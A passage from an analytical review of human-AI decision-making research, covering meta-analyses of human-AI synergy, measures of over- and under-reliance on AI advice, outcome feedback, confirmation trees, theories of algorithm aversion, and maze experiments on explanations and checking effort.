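| The better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.54 | +0.46 |

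All figures are Hedges' g. In the last column, augmentation and synergy are the same comparison, and their estimates differ only because they come from separate models. When Vaccaro and colleagues fitted both models to those 121 effects alone, both estimates were 0.39.

Average synergy is negative, so people with AI did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. The paper's discussion describes this as doing worse than "either" the human or the AI, which is easy to misread as worse than both. People with AI did 1.14 standard deviations better than the worse of the two.

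People gained more from AI help when the AI was better than they were (0.74) than when it was worse (0.40), so the split also doesn't show that people make poor use of a strong AI. The stronger AIs were about 1.3 standard deviations ahead of people, so closing nearly 60% of that gap still counted as a loss. The 60% figure is rough because each comparison uses its own standard deviation.

The average for synergy predicts little about a new setting. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, which gives a prediction interval from about −2.4 to +1.9. If true effects follow a normal distribution, about 42% of settings would show synergy. Among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 observed effects (44%) were positive. About three quarters of the variation in true effects is between experiments, and the rest is between conditions of the same experiment. A bank would therefore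 learn more from an experiment on a task like its own than from the overall average.

The average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out any one effect, experiment or paper. The augmentation result is less certain, because small studies reported larger gains over people alone than large ones did (p = 0.002). Publication bias may explain this pattern, so the true gain could be smaller than 0.64.

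### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, and give the hotel-review and bird tasks as examples. We can roughly check this using the published averages if we assume that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's and that people keep a right answer when the AI agrees.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
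|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases where exactly one of them is right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of those cases that people must have got right | 60% | 86% |
| Share they would get right by always siding with the better of the two | 69% | 61% |

People must have been good at telling whether they or the AI was right about the birds. They didn't need this ability to score 69% on the hotel reviews, because someone who sided with the AI in a random 78% of disagreements would have scored the same. The examples fit the suggestion, although some participants read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on each type of case, which may have helped them.

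The hotel result does not show what people did wrong, because very different behaviour produces the same accuracy. In terms of relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), all of these groups would score 69%:

| Right advice taken (RAIR) | Wrong advice resisted (RSR) | Disagreements in which people followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 100% | 29% |
| 78% | 22% | 78% |
| 88% | 0% | 92% |

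The people in the first row catch every mistake the AI makes but reject most of its corrections, while those in the last row accept every mistake. A designer would encourage the first group to use the AI more and teach the last group to check it, but the two groups look identical in a meta-analysis of final accuracy. The −0.23 is therefore evidence that people and AI were combined badly, but it doesn't show whether over-reliance or under-reliance was responsible.

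In theory, the loss is avoidable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that access to an AI can't make a person's decisions worse if the person combines its information with their own in the best possible way. Any loss must come from how people use the advice. But the best way to combine the information depends on how reliable the AI is, and Hullman and colleagues found that few experiments give participants enough information to work that out.

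### Is the baseline fair?

Vaccaro and colleagues measure synergy in each experiment by comparing the average performance of people with AI to that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. Averages from small groups contain chance error, so the higher of the two tends to be too high. This lowers measured synergy, even if people with AI do exactly as well as the better of the two.

The bias can be calculated for a simple case in which people and the AI are equally good, 30 people work alone, and the AI's accuracy on the chosen cases contains no chance error. The people's average then has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations. The bias is the standard error of the difference between people and the AI divided by √(2π), or about 0.07 standard deviations. If the AI's average had the same standard error as the people's, the bias would be about 0.10.

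The bias almost disappears once the true gap between people and the AI reaches half a standard deviation, because the better of the two then nearly always has the higher average. The gap was probably larger than that in most of the data, so the bias may explain a few hundredths of the −0.23 but can't explain the −0.54. It matters most for experiments that deliberately match the AI's performance to people's, as Bansal and colleagues did.

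The baseline also depends on hindsight. A hospital has to choose between its radiologists, the software and a combination before it knows which is best on its own patients. If it picks the wrong one, it does worse than the baseline.

A referee raised a different objection in the paper's *Peer Review Information*, published by Nature Human Behaviour. People supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly because they worry about rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and makes 10 mistakes, nine minor ones that each cause one unit of harm and a serious one that causes 100. A human checker catches the serious mistake but introduces 20 minor ones. Accuracy falls from 99% to 97.1%, which counts as negative synergy, but total harm falls from 109 units to 29.

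Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in the published version. They recommend measures that include the expected cost of each kind of error, and say augmentation is also a suitable measure for high-stakes work. Their data can't show how often human checks prevent serious errors, because most of the experiments counted all mistakes equally or used a single overall score.

### Tasks, explanations and division of labour

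Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish decision tasks, in which people choose from set options or give a number, from creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended such as a text. Synergy averaged −0.27 for decision tasks (−0.44 to −0.10) and +0.19 for creation tasks (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference was significant (p = 0.006), but the gain for creation tasks did not differ significantly from zero and was based on only 34 effects.

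Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks contain routine parts that an AI can do well, such as filling in the standard paragraphs of a document, while people supply the idea. The data also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the type of task may matter mostly because it is related to whether people or the AI perform better alone. On creation tasks, people with AI did 0.52 better than people alone and 1.07 better than the AI alone, so people were probably the stronger partner. On decision tasks, the corresponding figures were 0.65 and 0.22, so the AI was probably stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator in a separate regression, which can't distinguish these explanations.

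Synergy also varied by type of decision task. It averaged −0.53 for yes-or-no answers and −0.81 for numerical ones, but +0.11 when people chose among several categories. The generalization that AI advice fails on decisions therefore does not hold for many sorting tasks.

Explanations made almost no difference to synergy, which averaged −0.25 with them and −0.21 without. Showing the AI's confidence made a larger difference, with averages of −0.12 when it was shown and −0.29 when it was not, but neither difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to give less attention to both. This goes a little further than the evidence, because explanations could help in some settings and harm in others and still have an average effect near zero.

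They call for more research on dividing the work between people and AI in advance. In one of the three experiments that did so, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients, and the combination was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified the images on which it expected to beat a person and passed the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's summaries and 5.8 for those people wrote themselves. Three experiments are too few for a conclusion, but the first two suggest that it helps to give people and AI the parts that each does better.

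### What the older studies show about newer systems

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used systems that classify or predict, and it covers papers only up to a few months after chatbots became widely available. Average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers from 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues are cautious about reading this rise as progress, since researchers may have begun to design experiments that favour synergy.

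The same researchers have since tested the pattern on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, describe a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. The agents screened 15,495 records and extracted 1,955 effects from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
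| Systems | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Augmentation | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects available for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| I² for synergy | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The main pattern held, and the apparent progress towards synergy did not continue in this set of studies. This is useful evidence that the earlier result was not limited to older classifiers. But the same team used the same definitions and statistical model, so the new analysis doesn't test those choices. Only 9% of the effects could be compared with the performance of the AI alone, and experiments that measure the AI alone may differ from the rest.

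Some of the moderators changed in the newer data, where a division of labour was associated with more synergy (p = 0.031) and explanations with more augmentation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so errors in the extracted figures could be more common than they found. The agents relied on peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the AI systems tested will be weaker than those people now use.

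The 2024 data show losses on tasks where the AI is the stronger partner, and there will be more of these tasks as AI improves. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes a related "dominance trap", in which people correct the AI less because it is much better than they are. The referee predicted in 2023 that overall synergy would become rare as the technology progressed. The −0.35 is consistent with this, but neither the referee nor the data imply that human checks have become useless against rare errors.

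### Outcome feedback

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI without being told which answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that only 10 gave participants this outcome feedback during the main task. Those 10 papers contributed 98 of the 370 effects. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice.

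They then compared synergy in studies with and without feedback. The intervals in the table are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability under their models.

| | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effects | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Effects with AI explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

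Berger and colleagues found only weak evidence across all effects that feedback matters, with the data 2.4 times as likely if it does as if it does not. The evidence was fairly strong in studies with explanations, where the ratio was 21. They found no sign that feedback mattered in studies without explanations. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable.

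The loss with explanations and no feedback is clear, but the gain with both is uncertain because its interval includes zero and it rests on only 24 effects from at most four studies. Berger and colleagues count 172 effects with explanations in total, whereas the table Vaccaro and colleagues published lists 142. This difference of 30 effects is larger than the 24 behind the gain, so it could affect that result.

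Even a precise difference would not prove that feedback causes the gain, because nobody randomly assigned the studies to give feedback. For example, Bansal and colleagues, whose experiment provided 36 of the 98 effects that involved feedback, also matched the AI's accuracy to people's and paid for correct answers. Either feature could explain why their participants outperformed the AI.

Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by adding the earlier moderators to the model one at a time. The estimated effect of feedback remained positive in all 12 models. This makes those explanations less likely, but a variable that records only whether the person or the AI performed better can't account for how closely Bansal and colleagues had matched the two.

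Randomized comparisons within the feedback studies are less encouraging about explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave all participants feedback but gave explanations to only some, and the explanations did not reliably improve accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, another of the ten, found no significant benefit either. Feedback and explanations may still work well together, but these results make it less likely that the combination always produces a large gain.

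Feedback can also turn people away from an AI, as it did in the aversion experiments and in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. Whether this helps depends on how good the AI is and whether people can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Berger and colleagues examined three datasets that recorded every decision and found that participants moved towards a better AI over time only when the cases contained useful clues.

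An experiment could settle the question by randomly giving people feedback, explanations, both or neither. None of the 74 papers varied feedback in this way. If feedback raised performance by 0.6 standard deviations with explanations and not at all without them, an experiment with about 90 people in each of the four groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true difference were half as large, each group would need about 350 people. The experiment would also need two groups working without the AI, one with feedback and one without, because feedback may simply make people better at the task.

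### Pooling individual decisions

Distinguishing under-reliance from poor judgement of individual cases requires trial-level data, not just group averages. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined 10 datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting rearrest.

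People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. People adopted the AI's advice in 34% of the disagreements where it was right (RAIR) and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong (RSR). These two rates would sum to 100% if people couldn't tell right advice from wrong, so the sum of 114% means that they could, but only slightly.

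These figures show how the same people can gain from an AI and still do worse than it does. For every 100 cases:

- People corrected about seven of their own mistakes (34% of 21) and gave up about three right answers (20% of 13), a net gain of between four and five over working alone.
- Compared with copying the AI, they avoided about 10 of its mistakes (80% of 13) but rejected about 14 right answers (66% of 21), a net loss of between three and four.

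This is augmentation without synergy, the pattern in both meta-analyses. Campagner and colleagues derive general conditions for synergy that likewise depend on how well people and AI correct each other's errors. In these datasets, the larger problem was that people changed their minds too rarely. An equal-variance signal detection model supports this. It separates people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) from their general tendency to accept or reject advice (c). The average rates imply a low d′, about 0.4, and a c of about 0.6, which indicates reluctance to take advice.

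The 34% may be too low. In four of the 10 datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer how often people took its advice from the difference between the groups. When everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, the researchers recorded an acceptance rate of zero, even though nobody had a different answer to change. Easy cases in which the AI was right would often be recorded this way, which would lower the average. Two other datasets used colonoscopy videos that doctors judged twice, at least two weeks apart, so some apparent changes of mind may have been due to chance.

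### Asking a second person instead

Berger, Analytis and colleagues used the same data to test an alternative to advice, the hybrid confirmation tree. In this method, a person and the AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this by pairing the unaided judgements of people in each dataset.

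The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.5 points (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.3), but four of the individual datasets had intervals that included zero. To see where the gain comes from, suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and the first person's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| | AI advice | Tree, all errors unrelated | Tree, second person as in the data |
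|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (56% of cases) | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| Person right, AI wrong (14%) | 80% kept: 11.2 | 70% right: 9.8 | 47% right: 6.6 |
| Person wrong, AI right (24%) | 34% switched: 8.2 | 70% right: 16.8 | 71% right: 17.0 |
| Final accuracy | 75.4% | 82.6% | 79.6% |

If people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the tree beats both the person and the AI. In the real data, people and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, so the second person sided with the AI in 53% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong. At these rates, the tree still beats giving people the AI's advice by about four points, but it does no better than the AI alone.

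The tree is also worse than advice at catching the AI's mistakes. The tree was 12 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was wrong, and 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital that keeps a human check mainly to prevent rare, serious errors might therefore prefer advice, unless it finds that the second readers catch those errors.

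The comparison also favours the tree because it adds a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. A fairer comparison would give people AI advice and also call in a colleague when they disagree with it. The researchers acknowledge the extra cost and suggest reserving senior experts for the disagreements. Nobody in these datasets actually used the tree, and a second reader who knows that the first reader and the AI disagree may behave differently from one who judges an ordinary case.

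Explanations did not change the result much. The tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three, although the evidence for one of the three was weak. All three came from the hotel-review task, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and made poor tie-breakers.

### Six medical settings under one workflow

Pooled datasets differ in protocol as well as task. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) avoided differences in protocol by using one sequential workflow with 314 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings: knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and three kinds of endoscopy video. Participants rated their confidence in both their first and their final diagnosis.

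When the AI contradicted them, clinicians adopted its answer 28% of the time (22% to 33%). The published log-odds imply that in these disagreements they accepted about a third of the correct advice and rejected more than four fifths of the wrong advice. These figures are close to the 34% and 80% from the 10 datasets, despite different participants and cases. This agreement is the best evidence so far that people who have already answered tend to under-rely on AI. The tendency may not hold when the advice appears first, and Spillner and colleagues found that committing to an answer can make people more willing to accept wrong advice.

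Results again varied widely around the average. The log-odds imply that radiologists reading knee scans accepted only about 15% of the correct advice that contradicted them, while specialists reading spinal X-rays accepted about three quarters. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on the knee scans, which was not significant, and by 9.4 points on the X-rays. The X-ray specialists improved even though their AI was less accurate than they were, which fits the synergy that Vaccaro and colleagues found when people outperformed the AI. But the X-ray result comes from only seven specialists, who each read 12 images.

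Cabitza and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of two percentage points in their abstract but 3.5 (1.9 to 5.1) in their results. Their intervals also look too narrow. The interval for how often the 12 radiologists deferred to the AI is 12% to 15%, about as narrow as if all 1,440 of their decisions had been independent.

Their headline figure is an appropriate reliance score of 28%. When a clinician and the AI were both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence then rose, so a doctor who was already right and completely confident lowers the score. The 28% can't be compared with RAIR or RSR, and it does not mean that clinicians misused the AI in 72% of cases.

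They conclude that bias towards the AI was negligible and that failure to use good advice was the bigger problem. Their data fit the conclusion about unused advice, but calling the bias negligible is too reassuring for a hospital, since clinicians still gave up a correct diagnosis in about one in six of the disagreements where the AI was wrong.

### Reporting results so that others can combine them

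Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which most studies of generative AI still fail to do. They also want the field to agree on common standards for five parts of an experiment:

- a set of benchmark tasks
- the minimum quality that answers must reach
- how participants are paid
- a classification of the ways people and AI can work together
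- measures of performance, including time, cost and the consequences of different errors

They propose an open repository for the raw data, code, AI outputs and logs of what participants did. Berger, Burton and colleagues make a similar request for trial-level data. Their own work shows the need for such data, since only three of the 10 studies with feedback reported how people's use of the AI changed over the session. The other seven averaged early and late cases together, so a participant who learned to use the AI well halfway through looks the same as one who was mediocre throughout.

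A shared record of each decision would need to include the participant's identifier and answers, the AI's advice, the correct answer, the case's position in the series, and whether the participant had seen feedback or an explanation. Analysts could then calculate synergy and reliance from the same decisions. But for 236 of the 370 effects, people saw the AI's output while deciding, so there is no first answer to share. Researchers who want to keep that more realistic protocol could have the same people judge some of the cases without the AI in a separate session, as the colonoscopy study did.

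## Theories that reconcile over-reliance and under-reliance

In the 10 datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues combined, people rejected about two thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them and accepted about a fifth of the wrong advice. General distrust of AI could explain the first error, and general faith in it could explain the second, but neither explains both. Researchers have proposed several theories that might explain both, with different causes and therefore different remedies.

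### Capability and personal treatment

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose a Capability–Personalization Framework, in which people prefer an AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment in the task. For example, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer an AI's forecast of a product's sales but are reluctant to let an AI diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it can do both at least as well as a person. They are reluctant because they want those decisions to reflect their own circumstances.

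The team tested the idea on 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the studies covered 93 decision contexts, such as cancer diagnosis. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the context called for personal treatment. Where both conditions for preferring AI held, the average effect was +0.27 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In the other contexts, it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37).

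The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four combinations. The table shows its results without eight outliers.

| | AI rated more capable | AI rated less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal treatment unnecessary | +0.27 (106 effects) | −0.47 (92 effects) |
| Personal treatment necessary | −0.43 (27 effects) | −0.36 (181 effects) |

People were no more averse to AI when it failed both conditions than when it failed only one. If the effects of the two conditions simply added up, aversion should have been strongest when AI failed both. The result instead fits the claim that people prefer AI only when it meets both conditions. The pattern also held under other analysis choices, with the favourable combination averaging +0.20 when the ratings were split at their medians and +0.23 when only the better half of the studies was kept.

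The framework also improves forecasts. If true effects follow a normal distribution within each combination, about 81% of new settings in the favourable combination would show a preference for AI, and at least 80% in each of the others would show a preference for humans. But these figures describe how well the theory fits data the researchers already had. The supplement's main tables also total only 414 effects and about 38,000 participants, so they may not cover the final dataset.

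The preference for AI was also stronger for physical robots than for software, and for attitudes than for behaviour. It was stronger when each participant saw only the AI or only the human, and in countries with low unemployment. The preference for humans was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. The result for robots conflicts with that of Zehnle and colleagues, who found the most negative responses to robots, although they had only 13 effects for robots. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, told MIT in relation to unemployment that people who fear being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. Country averages can't show this, because the participants who disliked AI may not have been the ones worried about their jobs.

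### Can ratings made afterwards test the theory?

The coders rated contexts rather than participants' beliefs. If coders and participants share a general unease about AI in hospitals, the coders will rate it as less capable there and the participants will prefer a doctor. The ratings will then predict the preferences even if perceived capability doesn't influence anyone's choice. The studies in the supplement's list date from 2000 to 2022, so a coder's view of AI could also differ from that of participants two decades earlier.

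The supplement gives some evidence against the suspicion that any plausible ratings would have worked. Thirteen coders rated the same 93 contexts on how much they involved logical reasoning and emotion. When the team replaced one or both of the original dimensions with these ratings, no combination significantly predicted a preference for AI. With emotion in place of personal treatment, the averages were +0.07 and +0.18 where AI seemed more capable, and −0.53 and −0.50 where it seemed less capable. Perceived capability therefore accounts for much of the difference in preferences. It is also the rating most open to criticism as circular, because judging an AI more capable is close to preferring it.

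The evidence on personal treatment depends mostly on 27 effects, from only 14 samples, where the AI seemed more capable but the task seemed personal. Published effects in this group were 0.82 more favourable to AI than unpublished ones, so the average depends partly on which studies the team found.

A theory that gives each context a single rating can't explain why results differ within that context. The airline task would get the same rating whether or not participants had seen the model perform, yet 57% chose the model in one case and 43% in the other. People can also see the same task differently. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may see sorting applications as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal.

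For a stronger test, researchers could publish ratings for contexts that nobody has studied and then run the experiments. Repeated aversion in contexts that coders had rated as impersonal and well suited to AI would count against the theory. Researchers could also give randomly chosen participants evidence that the AI is more capable and see whether this changes their preference only when the task is impersonal.

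Even if the framework passed, it would predict only whose advice people prefer. Logg and colleagues found that people can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little.

### The same weight in every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, study people who know something the algorithm does not. They hypothesize that these people average their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weight every time, whether or not their extra knowledge matters in that case. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

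Suppose a shop manager forecasts weekly sales with the help of an AI and always gives its forecast half the weight. For ordinary products, the manager's typical error is 30 units and the AI's is 10. The manager also knows which products are on promotion, information the AI lacks. For these products, the manager's typical error is 10 units and the AI's is 20.

If the errors are unbiased and unrelated, the squared-error formula gives the AI an ideal weight of 900/1,000, or 0.9, for ordinary products and 100/500, or 0.2, for promoted ones. A manager who always gives the AI a weight of 0.5 therefore relies on it too little for ordinary products and too much for promoted ones. A researcher who tested only ordinary products would report that people distrust AI, while one who tested only promoted products would report excessive trust. With equal numbers of each, the ideal weights average 0.55, so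 the manager's reliance would look almost perfect.

The table shows the typical error (the root mean square) under different policies.

| Policy | Ordinary products | Promoted products | Both, in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 30.0 | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| AI alone | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.8 |
| Always half the weight to the AI | 15.8 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| Best constant weight (0.67) | 12.0 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
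| Ideal weight for each kind | 9.5 | 8.9 | 9.2 |

Persuading the manager to trust the AI more would reduce the overall error only from 13.7 to 12.9, and would make the forecasts for promoted products worse. Varying the weight would reduce the overall error to 9.2.

The weights don't have to be exact. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out what happens when people misjudge how good they are compared with their adviser. If the manager overestimated the ratio of squared errors in their own favour by a factor of three, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.08, and the overall error would still be only 10.0. Both weights are below the ideal, though, so overrating oneself causes under-reliance in every case and can't explain over-reliance.

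Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their hypothesis by asking online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, even though its workings remained hidden. This suggests that people use a constant weight partly because they don't know what information the algorithm has, so they can hardly correct for what it is missing.

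In the third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and had them adjust the algorithm's prediction using only their private information. Errors fell by 34%. In the shop, this would mean starting from the AI's forecast of 100 units and adding 30 for the promotion, instead of averaging 100 with a separate forecast of 140.

People and AI often use the same evidence, which increases the error caused by a constant weight. If the manager's and the AI's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the ideal weight on the AI's forecast for promoted products would fall from 0.2 to zero, because it would add nothing useful to the manager's forecast. For ordinary products, the ideal weight would rise from 0.9 to slightly above 1. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, who found that radiologists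 gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the correlation between the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls the second mistake correlation neglect. A radiologist who makes both mistakes can under-rely on an AI when its advice is based on new information and over-rely on it when its advice is based on what the radiologist has already seen.

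Other evidence fits a constant weight less well. Bednarik and Schultze cite four experiments with human advisers in which people chose either their own estimate or the adviser's in close to half of cases and took the simple average in only about 20%. A stable average weight can therefore hide large changes from case to case. In yes-or-no decisions, people with a constant weight would switch to the advice equally often whether it was right or wrong. In Berger, Analytis and colleagues' data, people switched somewhat more often when it was right, so they responded weakly to the case. The theory would be wrong if people's weights closely followed the AI's relative accuracy from one case to the next.

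### Telling right advice from wrong

In a signal-detection model, this weak response reflects a limit on people's judgement. Whenever the AI disagrees with a person, the person forms an impression of how believable its advice is and accepts the advice if that impression passes a threshold. Right advice seems more believable on average, but some wrong advice seems more believable than some right advice.

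Two numbers describe this person. The distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations, is d′, which measures discrimination. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is c, which is positive for people who are reluctant to accept advice. If Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value, then

share of right advice accepted (RAIR) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

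share of wrong advice rejected (RSR) = Φ(d′/2 + c)

The first row of the table uses the average rates from the 10 datasets, and the other rows show what would happen if the threshold or discrimination changed. In every 100 cases, the AI is right in 21 disagreements and wrong in 13.

| d′ | c | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Mistakes in the 34 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
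| 0.43 | 0.63 | 66% | 20% | 16.5 |
| 0.43 | 0 | 41% | 41% | 14.1 |
| 0.43 | −0.63 | 20% | 66% | 12.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 45% | 8% | 10.6 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 23% | 23% | 7.7 |

If people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice stays at d′ = 0.43, a campaign for more trust moves them down the first three rows, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. A campaign for more scepticism has the opposite effect. Improving that ability reduces both errors, as the first and fourth rows show.

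Weak discrimination also makes it hard to outperform the AI. Someone who accepted all its advice would make 13 mistakes in these disagreements. Someone with a d′ of 0.43 who used the best possible threshold would accept about 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice, and would still make 12.5 mistakes.

Designers can use the model to see what an intervention changed. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car task, c fell from −0.31 to −0.56 across all advice, while d′ rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, so the extra information mostly lowered the threshold. Cognitive forcing in the meal task seems to have changed both measures. The rough averages imply that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and that c rose from about −0.5 to −0.2, which made participants lose some right answers.

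These calculations describe behaviour more than they explain it. Any pair of acceptance rates can be converted into a d′ and a c, so a single pair can't prove the model wrong. Researchers could test the model by changing something that should affect only the threshold, such as the penalty for accepting wrong advice. The model would fail if d′ also changed. Researchers could also ask people how confident they are in the advice, which reveals several thresholds at once.

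Averaging across people can also make discrimination look worse than it is. Suppose everyone has a d′ of 1.5, but half of them are very reluctant to accept advice (c = 1.5) and half are very willing (c = −1.5). The group would accept 61% of right advice and reject 61% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of only 0.54. To distinguish poor judgement from differences in caution, researchers need data on each participant's decisions.

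### The cost of checking

People may accept an AI's mistake that they could have found, because looking for it takes too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort and reward of engaging with a task against those of accepting the AI's answer. If so, over-reliance should fall when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable. An explanation should help only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone.

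The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which was right. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its choice, and others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of turns. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall. Five studies with 731 participants in total, some of whose data served in more than one study, produced these results:

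- Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones.
- Highlighted routes reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones. The researchers had predicted a reduction on medium mazes too.
- Written directions led to more over-reliance than highlights, and were no better than having no explanation.
- On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned a bonus of $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.
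- People were willing to give up more pay for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for highlights than for written directions.

In one version, the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that over-reliance has no unavoidable minimum. But only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong answers each. Zero acceptances in about 45 decisions would be consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to roughly 7%, even if every decision were independent.

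If a check always reveals the right exit and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking earns an average of 10 extra cents per maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The standard pay of $4 for 20 minutes is 20 cents a minute, so checking is worth up to about 30 seconds of a participant's time at the higher bonus, but less than one second at the lower one. Participants who accept the AI's answer without checking may therefore be making a sensible choice when a right answer earns one cent.

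The theory can account for why explanations so often fail. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study were too easy for explanations to save effort, and that the arguments about law questions were too hard to follow. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports Vasconcelos's view that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much less work to check than the task is to do by hand.

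Explanations based on effort are easy to construct after the results are known. Vasconcelos and colleagues give two reasons why cognitive forcing works, that it makes the task harder and that it makes relying on the AI take more effort. The second fits their theory, but the first is hard to reconcile with their finding that people over-relied more on harder mazes. Researchers would have to measure the effort of each option in advance, for instance by timing people, before a failed prediction could count against the theory.

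Another result is harder to explain. In the student support task, Spillner and colleagues found that having people decide first made them more likely to accept wrong advice. It should have made them less likely to, because someone who has already made a decision has done much of the work of engaging with the task.

The maze studies also provide little evidence about under-reliance, because they measured how often people accepted wrong answers. The theory doesn't explain why people would reject good advice after looking at it carefully.

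### When checking is impossible

More effort helps only if it can lead to an answer. A patient person can solve even a large maze, but a biography may fit two professions equally well no matter how long someone reads it. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) call this second kind of difficulty "decision difficulty". They studied it with the biography task from the experiment on long sessions.

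The researchers picked 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly and measured how much people disagreed about each one without its help. If a is the share of people who gave the most common answer, then

decision difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

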